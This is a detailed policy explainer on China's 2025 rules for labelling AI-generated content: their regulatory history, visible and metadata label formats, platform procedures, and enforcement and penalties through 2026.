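# China's 2025 Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content

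## How China came to require AI labels, 2019 to March 2025

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) (the Measures) require online services in China to label AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Four agencies issued them: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is the internet regulator and leads on the subject, the national broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for public security and for industry and information technology. The agencies signed the text on 7 March 2025, the CAC published it on 14 March, and it took effect on 1 September. It also circulates in English as the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated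 by artificial intelligence* (2025) (GB 45438-2025, the Standard), specifies how the labels must look and what data they must contain. It also took effect on 1 September.

The duties fall on providers (companies whose services generate or edit content with AI), on platforms where users publish and share content, such as Douyin and Weibo, on app stores, and on users.

Both documents distinguish explicit from implicit labels. Users can plainly see or hear an explicit label, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice before an audio clip. An implicit label is in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it. According to the Standard, explicit labels are mainly meant to alert the public, and implicit labels to record information about the content.

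An implicit label can be file metadata or a digital watermark. File metadata is descriptive data stored alongside a file's content, such as its source and attributes. Software can read it easily, but it is also easy to lose. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a Substack newsletter analysis, lists screenshots and format conversion among the things that can remove it. A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in the pixels or the sound, so it can remain when the content is moved to a new file, but it is harder to build. The Measures require the metadata label and only encourage the watermark.

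### The rules of 2019 to 2023

China issued its first labelling requirement in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), a set of provisions on online audio and video services issued jointly with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 requires services and users to conspicuously label "non-genuine" audio and video made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology, and bars them from using such technology to make or spread fake news. An official explained the concern behind the rule in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a question-and-answer text on the provisions, warning that deepfakes could create political, national and public security risks.

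The next rule was part of a regulation on feeds, rankings and search results, which four agencies issued in December 2021 and which took effect in March 2022. Stanford's DigiChina project translated it as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Under Article 9, a recommendation service that finds unlabelled algorithm-generated information must label it before letting it spread further.

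Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, described this as the first labelling requirement at the dissemination stage in a February 2026 article, available in English as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. But Article 12 of the 2019 text already required audio and video services to halt any unlabelled item until it had a conspicuous label, and to deploy technology to detect non-genuine material. The 2021 provisions extended the duty to generated text and images and added their own fines.

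The architecture that the Measures still use dates from the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued these provisions in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 16 requires providers to attach technical marks that do not interfere with use, and to keep logs. This is the origin of the implicit label. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public, and lists the cases:

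- chatbots and writing tools that simulate a natural person;
- voice synthesis, voice imitation, and edits that significantly change a person's identifying features;
- face generation, face swapping, and the manipulation of faces or gestures;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- other services that generate or significantly alter content.

Providers of other deep synthesis services only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 prohibits anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of label.

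The list still matters because Article 4 of the Measures requires explicit labels only from services on it. The list's last item is broad enough to cover almost any generator, so the main limit on the requirement is the condition about confusing or misleading the public. OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. The condition does not apply to implicit labels.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, added very little on labels. Seven agencies signed them in the months after chatbots became a mass product. Article 12 just requires providers to label images, video and other output according to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 2 usefully excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it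 to the mainland public.

### The practice guide of August 2023

None of these rules specified how large a visible label should be or what data a hidden one should contain. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, first addressed these details in a guide. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) reports that the draft came out on 8 August 2023 with a three-day comment period. The final version followed on 25 August.

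Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), a law-firm summary of the guide, gives the specifications. Images and videos should carry a notice such as "Generated by AI", preferably in a corner, that covers at least 0.3% of the screen or is at least 20 pixels tall. Files should carry a metadata entry under the keyword "AIGC" with three fields: the service provider, the time and a content ID. The guide also called for hidden watermarks in images, video and audio. Any five consecutive seconds of an original video, or ten of an audio clip, should contain the whole watermark, as should any section of an image that measures at least 384 by 384 pixels and makes up more than half of the image. The watermark would therefore remain if a user trimmed a clip or cropped a picture within these limits.

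The Standard of 2025 kept the "AIGC" keyword but changed much of the rest. Label text on an image must now be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. For an image whose shortest side is 1,080 pixels, that is 54 pixels, compared with the guide's 20. The metadata entry now has seven fields instead of three. It no longer includes the time, but it records whether the content is definitely, possibly or only suspected to be AI-generated, and it has room for the platform that distributed the content as well as the provider that made it. The Standard also made the watermark optional.

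That last change deliberately relaxed the requirement. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes a question-and-answer text on the Measures in which the CAC explained that watermarks in multimedia files, like hidden labels in plain text, remained technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Yu conceded that the industry regards watermarking as the robust solution, but argued that many small and medium-sized sites lacked the skill for it. Between 2023 and 2025, the rules came to require more noticeable visible labels, and the compulsory hidden labels came to cost less to make but were more easily lost.

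### From the 2024 drafts to the final texts

The CAC published drafts of both the Measures and the Standard on 14 September 2024, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*. A summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright allows a comparison of the drafts with the final texts on several points. The drafts already had most of the final structure: explicit and implicit labels, three levels of certainty for platforms, and duties for app stores and users. Like the final version, the draft Measures set no penalties of their own.

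The final Measures dropped the draft's express exclusion of organisations that do not serve the public in mainland China. Article 2 instead defines their scope by reference to the rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023. A company that uses generative AI only for its own staff can probably still rely on the exclusion in the 2023 interim measures. The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no such exclusion, only the condition that the technology is used to provide internet information services. Lawyers must now read several regulations together to determine whether such a company is covered.

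The draft required app stores to verify, before releasing an app, that its provider had switched on the labelling function. The final Article 7 instead requires them to ask whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, to check the provider's documents on labelling. Checking documents is less work than testing a function, but it gives less assurance that the app's output carries a label.

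Geopolitechs cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, as saying that the drafters devoted much of their attention to what platforms should do about unlabelled uploads. Large platforms took part in pilot tests, and cost also shaped the outcome. Yu wrote that the system does not compel platforms to detect AI content and instead relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify. This is in tension with the 2019 provisions, which are still in force and require audio and video services to deploy detection technology.

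### The legal rank of the three layers

Yu describes the result as "1+1+N": one normative document, one mandatory national standard and a growing number of practice guides.

The CAC calls the Measures a normative document (规范性文件). This places them below the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes as a departmental rule, a regulation made by ministries. Four agencies issued the 2021 provisions as a numbered order, whereas the Measures went out as a notice to local offices, as the 2019 provisions had. The Measures therefore rely on higher-ranking rules. Article 4 ties explicit labels to Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 5 ties implicit labels to Article 16, and Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws and rules. OCPL accordingly treats the Measures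 as implementing rules that leave the older duties in force.

The Standard is a mandatory national standard, marked by the prefix "GB"; the prefix "GB/T" marks standards that are only recommended. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes a mandatory standard as having authority close to that of law, and adds that compliance staff may find it more important in practice because it contains the instructions they have to carry out. Article 11 of the Measures also obliges providers and platforms to follow mandatory national standards.

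Practice guides are not binding, but they can be issued quickly. The 2023 guide went from draft to final text in 17 days. TC260 issued another together with the Measures, on the codes that identify service providers, and has added more since.

### Why the government wanted labels

The CAC's stated reasons for requiring labels are the misuse of generative tools and the accelerating spread of false information. Yu gives a longer list that includes deepfake fraud, harm to citizens' rights, and threats to social stability and national security.

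Geopolitechs describes several incidents that illustrate officials' concerns. During the National Day holiday of October 2024, fake videos using the cloned voice of Lei Jun, chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. Some of them included insults in his voice. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated image of a child under rubble circulated as a real photograph. On 10 March 2025, a man surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a celebrity's gambling losses. Police announced the case on 14 March, the day the Measures appeared, and Xu received eight days of administrative detention. These incidents all happened after the rules were drafted in September 2024, so they cannot have prompted them.

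The texts support the official account well on explicit labels. The duty to label depends on whether content might mislead the public, and the items listed in Article 17 look like impersonation techniques, such as voice cloning, face swapping and chatbots that pass for people. On fraud, Article 12 of the Measures directs providers and platforms to share label information to help fight crime.

Outside observers also see labels as part of China's wider system for tracing and controlling what people publish. DigiChina introduced its translation of the 2022 draft, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions* (2022), as rules on labels and "content controls for synthetic media". OCPL describes implicit labels as a chain of provenance that platforms and authorities can check independently.

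The evidence for this is strong, and much of it is official. The CAC's press statement on the Measures, carried on zgm.cn, says labels are for "supervision and tracing" (监督溯源) as well as for alerting the public. The CAC's question-and-answer text lists "who generated it" among the questions the Measures should settle, though readers have little need to know this if they only want to know whether a picture is real. Implicit labels are compulsory even where nobody could be misled. Article 9 of the Measures allows a user to obtain a file without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

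The label names the provider and gives the item a unique number, but it does not name the user. However, the Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by mobile number or identity card, and to keep logs. An investigator could in principle take the number from a file to the provider and learn who made the file. The provisions also require providers to review both users' inputs and the system's outputs, and to keep their services to the "correct political direction".

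Tracing was not the CAC's overriding aim, however. To save platforms money, it chose metadata that retains only the last platform a file passed through, instead of keeping the 2023 guide's watermarks and recording every platform.

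## What the Measures and the technical standard require

Suppose a user in China asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social platform. The company behind the generator must put a visible label on the picture and a hidden one in the file. The platform must read the hidden label, show a notice next to the post and add its own details to the file. The user must declare that AI made the picture.

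The Standard defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers AI generation to the public, including through a programming interface that other companies build into their own apps.

### The visible label

Article 4 of the Measures requires the services listed in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions to add explicit labels where those services might confuse or mislead the public. Appendix B of the Standard updates that list and names text-to-image tools, music generators, and tools that make video from text or images. The appendix is non-binding and keeps the condition about misleading the public, but operators of image generators would still find it hard to argue that the duty does not apply.

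The label on a picture must consist of words and include two elements. The first is "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", and the second is "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesised). "AI生成" is therefore enough, but "AI" alone is not. On a literal reading, the English phrase "AI-generated" is also insufficient, because the second element has to be in Chinese.

The words must be at an edge or in a corner, in a legible typeface, and their height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. For the flooded street image, that is 51.2 pixels, so 52 in practice. The Standard has a colour rule for labels on text but not for labels on images. Pale grey words on a pale sky could therefore meet its measurements but fall short of Article 4, which requires the label to be conspicuous.

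The rules for other media follow the same pattern:

| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible type and colour |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; middle and end optional | 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds at normal speed |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
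| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; later points optional | 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interface | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Continuous display, in legible type and colour |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". In the article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the CAC explained that labels interrupt reading and listening more than they interrupt looking at a picture, and that some audio clips are too short for a spoken notice. The corner mark for text borrows from the "TM" sign on trademarks and the "CCC" mark on certified products. Both the rhythm and the corner mark are unobtrusive, but the rhythm only warns listeners who have learned what it means.

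The two-second minimum for video labels is low. A ten-minute film can comply by showing a label only in its opening moments, so a clip cut from the middle will have no visible label. Article 4 also requires a notice around the video player, but the notice does not carry over when the video is posted on another site.

A chatbot can rely on a permanent line of text at the bottom of its window to label what the user reads there. If the service lets users download, copy or export content, however, the Measures require the provider to ensure that the resulting file contains an explicit label.

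### The metadata label

Article 5 requires providers to write an implicit label into the file's metadata, whether or not the content could mislead anyone. The label must record that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number. Appendix E of the Standard sets the format, a field whose name includes "AIGC" and whose value is a string in JSON, a common text format for structured data. If an imaginary provider called ExampleAI made the flooded street, the string could look like this, although in the file it runs on as a single line:

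```
{"AIGC":{
"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"ExampleAI",
"ProduceID":"EX-20261014-000731",
"ReservedCode1":"7c1f0a93e5d2486bb04e91fa35c8d7620e9a14bf",
"ContentPropagator":"ExampleAI",
"PropagateID":"EX-20261014-000731",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The seven fields have these functions:

- `Label` gives the degree of certainty. The value 1 means that the content is AI-generated, 2 that it may be, and 3 that it is suspected to be.
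- `ContentProducer` holds the provider's name or code.
- `ProduceID` is the provider's unique number for this picture.
- `ReservedCode1` is optional space for security data from the provider, such as a digital signature.
- `ContentPropagator` holds the name or code of the platform that distributed the picture.
- `PropagateID` is that platform's unique number for it.
- `ReservedCode2` is optional space for the platform's security data.

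No platform has handled the picture yet, so the provider fills the two platform fields with its own name and number. The values should consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a company with a Chinese name normally needs a romanised name or a code. TC260 published rules for such codes in March 2025.

A digital signature is a value that the provider computes from the data with a secret key so that others can check whether anyone has altered the data. The Standard gives a string of 40 letters and digits as an example but does not specify which fields a signature must cover. A signature that covered the platform fields would fail verification as soon as a platform rewrote them, so it would make sense for a provider to sign only its own fields.

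When the user posts the picture on an imaginary platform called SampleSocial, the platform keeps the provider's details and replaces the values of two fields:

```
{"AIGC":{
"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"ExampleAI",
"ProduceID":"EX-20261014-000731",
"ReservedCode1":"7c1f0a93e5d2486bb04e91fa35c8d7620e9a14bf",
"ContentPropagator":"SampleSocial",
"PropagateID":"SS-88120457",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

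If someone downloads this file and posts it on a second platform, that platform overwrites the same two fields. The Standard allows only one metadata label per file, so SampleSocial disappears from the string. An investigator can see who made the picture and who distributed it last, but not which platforms carried it in between. The CAC rejected a record of the whole chain because of its cost, though Yu acknowledged that it would make tracing more effective.

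### What platforms must do with an upload

Article 6 of the Measures sets out a procedure for platforms:

1. The platform checks the file's metadata for an implicit label. If the label clearly marks the content as AI-generated, the platform tells the public that it is.
2. If the platform finds no implicit label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells the public that it may be.
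3. If there is no implicit label and no declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation, it tells the public that it suspects the content to be AI-generated.

In each case the platform must place a conspicuous notice around the content. It must also record in the metadata the degree of certainty that the content is AI-generated, its own name or code, and its own content number. The three notices match the `Label` values 1, 2 and 3. Platforms must also offer a labelling function and remind users to declare AI content.

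The order of the steps has some odd results. If another user posts a screenshot of the flooded street without a declaration, the words "AI生成" are still visible but the metadata is gone. A platform that notices the words may only label the picture "suspected", even though the original provider marked it as AI-generated. When a user declares that they used AI, the notice is "may be", presumably because the platform has only the user's declaration as evidence.

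Article 6 also does not cover a file that arrives from another platform with the value 2 or 3. Step 1 applies to metadata that clearly marks content as AI-generated, and steps 2 and 3 apply to files with no implicit label. The second platform would presumably repeat the first one's notice, but Article 6 does not explicitly require this.

### Whether platforms must detect AI content

Reading the metadata is compulsory. Article 6 requires platforms to check for an implicit label, and a platform that never looks is in breach.

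Step 3 is worded differently, in that a platform must label the AI content it detects, but the article doesn't require it to run a detector or have staff search for such content. A platform without any detection tools could let the screenshot through and still comply with this step. Yu also reads the system as not making detection mandatory, given what platforms are able to recognise.

This is good evidence of how the regulator understood the Measures in February 2026, but it is not a binding interpretation and does not cancel the detection duty that the 2019 provisions place on audio and video services.

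In May 2026 the CAC asked more of short-video platforms, telling them to check the labels on new videos more closely, work back through existing videos in batches, and add or correct labels where necessary. Platforms would probably need some form of detection, by software or human reviewers, to find unlabelled AI videos in their back catalogues.

Zhang Xiaowen's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on the news portal China.com.cn, describes the short-video rules as requiring platforms to build detection models and creators to show the AI label within the first three seconds. The CAC's July 2026 notice on the same campaign mentions neither requirement, so the commentary is weak evidence that they exist.

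On balance, the Measures require platforms to check metadata and act on what they find, but impose no general duty to detect AI-generated content. This is probably still the case for text and images. Short-video platforms face greater demands under the older provisions and the 2026 campaign.

### Users, app stores and files without a visible label

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and apply the platform's label. In May 2026, the CAC required short-video platforms to make users choose one of six options before publishing: fictional or staged content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, or no label needed. "No label needed" does not appear on the video's page. Users can still choose it to avoid labeling an AI-generated video, but they now have to make a false statement, whereas before they could ignore a reminder.

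Article 10 also bars everyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and from supplying tools or services to do so. The ban on forgery also protects genuine material, since a false AI label could discredit a real photograph. The word "maliciously" narrows the prohibition, but the Measures do not define it. A user who crops out a label to improve a picture's composition has probably not breached Article 10. Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions prohibits removing labels by technical means, without requiring malice.

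Under Article 7, app stores have the lighter task of asking developers about AI generation and checking their labelling documents. Yu's article describes app stores as verifying "labeling functions", which is more than Article 7 requires. Article 12 also requires providers to submit labelling documents to the authorities when they register their algorithms or undergo a security assessment, and Article 8 requires them to explain their labels in the user agreement.

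Under Article 9, a provider may supply an image without a visible text label if the user asks for one, for example to use in a poster. The user agreement must spell out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for how the file is used, and the provider must keep logs, including information on who received the file, for at least six months.

The exception covers only the explicit label. Article 5 has no such exception, so the metadata string stays in the file. If the designer posts the picture online without an explicit label, the platform should find the value 1 in the metadata and add its own notice. If the designer's editing software has removed the metadata, labeling depends on the designer's declaration. In its question-and-answer text, the CAC states that such users must declare the content and add an explicit label before they publish it.

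The same text also says that where the state has separate labelling rules for a particular activity, those rules take precedence. The CAC refers to a clause in the 2023 interim measures that covers news publishing, film production, and literature and art.

### The guides of August 2025

The Standard specifies what the metadata string contains but not exactly where it goes in each type of file. TC260 covered such details in six practice guides, which it adopted on 28 August 2025, four days before the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025), a summary by a regulatory news service, lists their subjects as metadata labels for text, image, audio and video files, metadata security, and a detection framework.

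The guide on images specifies where a provider should write the string and where a platform should look for it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, the guide covers six groups of formats and builds on XMP, a widely used system for embedding metadata. If the image of the flooded street is a JPEG, the string goes into the file's APP1 segment; if it is a PNG, the string goes into an iTXt chunk. The guide also allows some alternative locations and includes sample code.

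Its counterpart for video covers MP4, MOV, AVI, MKV, WebM and FLV files. It includes worked examples with ffmpeg and exiftool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025). Both programs are free and can remove metadata as easily as they add it.

The security guide deals with forged and transplanted labels. Someone could copy the string from the flooded-street file into a genuine news photograph, and a signature over the string alone would still be valid. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025) describes how the provider ties the label to the content, using either a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if the file's data change) or a content fingerprint derived from features of the picture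 or sound. A platform can then check whether the label belongs to the file. The provider can let everyone verify the security data, or only selected parties.

None of this helps if someone deletes the label, because nothing is left to verify. A digital watermark could survive the deletion. Article 5 of the Measures encourages watermarks and the Standard permits them, but neither requires them, because they are costly and require technical skill. The CAC instead left the two reserved fields for companies that wanted more protection than plain metadata offers.

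The detection guide is relevant to step 3 of Article 6. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), it recommends how to design, develop, use and test technology that helps platforms identify suspected AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The guide is not binding, so it helps platforms that choose to detect AI content but does not require others to do so.

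### Additions in 2026

The CAC appears to have left the text of the Measures and the Standard unchanged since they took effect and to have made additions separately, such as the six options for short videos. In the article, Yu announced further work on watermarks, detection and mutual recognition of implicit labels between platforms. Yu also promised labelling guides for AI agents and for digital virtual humans, the computer-generated presenters and characters that Chinese companies use in advertising and livestreams. Neither guide seems to have appeared by December 2026.

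The CAC published a separate draft regulation for virtual humans on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' analyses, the draft extends the existing rules on deep synthesis, AI-generated content and personal information to digital avatars. It will probably apply not just to AI developers but also to other businesses in the commercial chain, including brands that use avatars in their advertising, according to the same source.

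## Compliance and enforcement, September 2025 to December 2026

The large platforms began labelling AI content as soon as the Measures took effect in September 2025. Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* covered the first changes, including a Weibo option to report unlabelled AI content. The newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested 20 apps that month. Ten AI apps labelled their output, but platforms missed AI content that the testers uploaded without declaring it. Labelling is harder for platforms because, unlike AI providers, they often have to work out whether AI made the content.

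### The official figures after four months

In the February 2026 article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the CAC wrote that mainstream services had "largely complied" after four months. The main providers, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin, had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of text, images, audio and video, and had given users more than 1 billion labelled files. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other large platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items.

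Files make up less than 1% of the 150 billion items, so most of the total is probably chatbot answers. The total therefore rises with chatbot use and is a poor measure of the fake images and videos that worried the regulators.

The 220 million notices are more relevant, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of AI items that went unlabelled, which Yu did not estimate. For a rough comparison, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, puts the number of AI audio and video clips made in China in 2025 at more than 2 billion, 14 times as many as the year before. At an even pace, that would be about 670 million clips in the last four months of the year, and probably more, because output was growing. Even if platforms had put every notice on a clip, they would have covered only about a third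 of them. The rest did not necessarily break the rules, because many clips never reach a public platform and the CAC counted only major platforms.

Yu also cited a survey of internet users that TC260's secretariat conducted one month after the rules took effect. It found that 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news and video sites, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them recognise AI content. The first result is decent evidence that labels became more visible. The second is weaker because the survey asked people whether labels helped them recognise AI content but didn't test whether they could. TC260 had also helped to build the system it was assessing.

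### Enforcement in 2026

On 12 February the CAC announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. According to TechNode, the violations included fabricated stories, invented incidents and impersonation of public figures. The accounts had both deceived people and omitted the AI label, and the CAC's totals do not separate deception from missing labels.

On 13 February 2026, Xiaohongshu said that it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts (Dou 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). The announcement came during a dispute over Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance video model whose realistic clips imitated public figures and well-known films. Three days earlier, ByteDance's team had suspended the use of real images and videos as reference material. Xiaohongshu can apply its limit only to posts that it recognises as AI-generated,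 and a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk still found many unlabelled AI videos on the platform that month, according to OCPL.

On 28 April the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), Maoxiang (Catbox), an app for creating and talking to virtual characters, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. The published accounts do not make clear which labels were missing or what happened to the staff.

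Less than three months earlier, Yu had named Doubao, another ByteDance product, among the services that were labelling their output. ByteDance also has ample money and engineers, so cost is unlikely to explain its failures.

A larger number of account removals followed in May. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports more than 98,000 removals, about seven times the February figure. The comparison is rough because the summary does not give the period covered.

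#### The short-video campaign

The CAC also began its drive to label short videos in May. According to a commentary by Zhang Xiaowen, platforms fully implemented it on 14 June. Zhang writes that platforms no longer distribute videos without a proper label, and that users who conceal AI content risk removal of the video, reduced reach or a ban. Zhang also gives a minimum label size of 5% of the picture's width. On an upright phone video, this equals the Standard's minimum of 5% of the shortest side, but on a widescreen video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels it would be 96 pixels instead of 54. The CAC's notices do not confirm this stricter size.

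On 10 July the CAC reported that, in almost two months, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. The CAC also had local regulators summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced the rules strictly.

The campaign covers a broader problem than the Measures do. Its totals combine unlabelled AI videos with unlabelled acting, so it is impossible to tell how much of the campaign concerned AI. All the cases the CAC described were staged stories without a "fictional" label, such as a supposed single father delivering takeaway meals with his child, or a Bentley driver rescuing stranded newlyweds.

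The broadcasting regulator has its own requirement that broadcast and online programmes that use AI carry a label, according to Chuanguan News's *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识*, a report on a 2026 government press conference. This probably extends to micro-dramas, serials watched on phones with episodes of a minute or two. The regulator also prohibits using AI to distort existing works, even if the result is labelled.

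#### The campaign against AI misuse

The CAC started a separate campaign on AI applications in April. The first stage targeted missing labels, along with unregistered models, weak content filters and the deliberate contamination of training data. By 6 July the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and 26,000 accounts, and had removed more than 6 million items. It did not publish a separate count for labelling violations. It also reported that Huawei's app store had added a review of labelling for generative AI services, and that the regulator in Jiangsu province had opened a channel for the public to report missing labels.

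The second stage dealt with false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and automated accounts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures cover AI misuse in general. The examples in the CAC's statement include fake disaster scenes, AI remakes of classic novels with lurid new plots, and disturbing cartoons aimed at children, most of which would have been unacceptable to the CAC even with a label.

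The clearest published case under the Measures, described by the CAC on 15 September, involved a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. A company in Sichuan operated the app, which offered AI chat and image generation but put no explicit label on its output, no implicit label in the metadata and no explicit label on exported files. The company had also skipped a required security assessment. The regulators ordered the mini-program offline, citing the Measures, the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the rules on security assessments. Because the company had broken several rules, the case does not show whether missing labels alone would lead to a shutdown.

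### Penalties

Article 13 of the Measures leaves penalties to other laws and rules, so the authorities have to rely on older texts, two of which cover labelling failures fairly well. Under the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, they can fine a service that spreads unlabelled AI content 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Where no other law sets a penalty, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI allow them to issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

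The warnings and correction orders against ByteDance match the 2023 list. The CAC also accused the three products of violating the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan. They also added an article on AI, which states policy on research, ethics and risk monitoring but sets no penalty for missing labels. A labelling failure could presumably lead to a large fine only if regulators also treated it as a breach of another duty under the law.

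As of early December 2026, the CAC does not appear to have published any fine for a labelling failure. Six of the ten cases in the batch that included the Sichuan mini-program ended in fines, all for breaches of the laws on cybersecurity, data or personal information. The batch's two cases about AI services ended without fines. The CAC had the mini-program taken down, and it gave a warning and a correction order to a company that had resold access to AI models without a security assessment.

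The system can be harsh even without fines. Losing its only product could hurt a small operator far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan would, and losing a video account could do the same to a user who makes a living from it. For ByteDance, however, a warning has little effect beyond embarrassment and the consequences for the responsible staff.

#### False content that carries a label

Under the Measures, labeling false or harmful content is not a defence for publishing it. Later enforcement cases are consistent with this. On 6 November the CAC reported that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts in a drive against AI impersonation of public figures. Some accounts had used celebrities' faces and cloned voices to sell goods without permission, and others had falsely claimed that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. The CAC objected to the lack of permission,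 the false claims and the vulgar content. It did not mention missing labels, so adding them would probably not have prevented action against the accounts.

The police take a similar approach to rumours. On 24 November the public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau published ten cases from 2026 in which people had used AI tools to invent and spread rumours (Liang Qiuping and Hao Ping, 2026, *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例*). According to OCPL, the CAC mostly deals with providers and platforms, and the police with individual users. It is unclear how the two refer cases to each other.

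Labeling is one of several obligations for users. Someone who posts a harmless AI-generated picture without a label risks losing reach or their account. Someone who invents a disaster may face police action, and an "AI生成" label would probably not prevent that if the public still believed the story.

### Why unlabelled content persists

Some providers charge for files without a visible label, which the Measures let them supply as an exception when users ask. OCPL found in mid-2026 that Jimeng AI, one of the three products in the April case, put visible marks on free users' output and offered paying users output without them. This is not necessarily a violation, because the Measures do not regulate the price of such files, but it gives users who don't want to pay a reason to remove the label.

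ByteDance's labeling practice varies by product. Its Dramart service for short AI videos explains the legal requirements to users who choose the option without a visible mark. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0, to which the Chinese rules do not apply, omits the mark by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN and post the results on Chinese platforms, which then receive videos without a Chinese provider's label and often without a declaration from the user.

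Users and software also often remove labels, or lose them by accident, after a file has left the provider.

Platforms then depend on detection software and human reviewers, which miss a lot. In early June, about two months into the campaign on AI applications, OCPL still found many unlabeled videos on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels that were obviously AI-generated. This finding came from one person's browsing, so it shows that such videos were easy to find but not how common they were.

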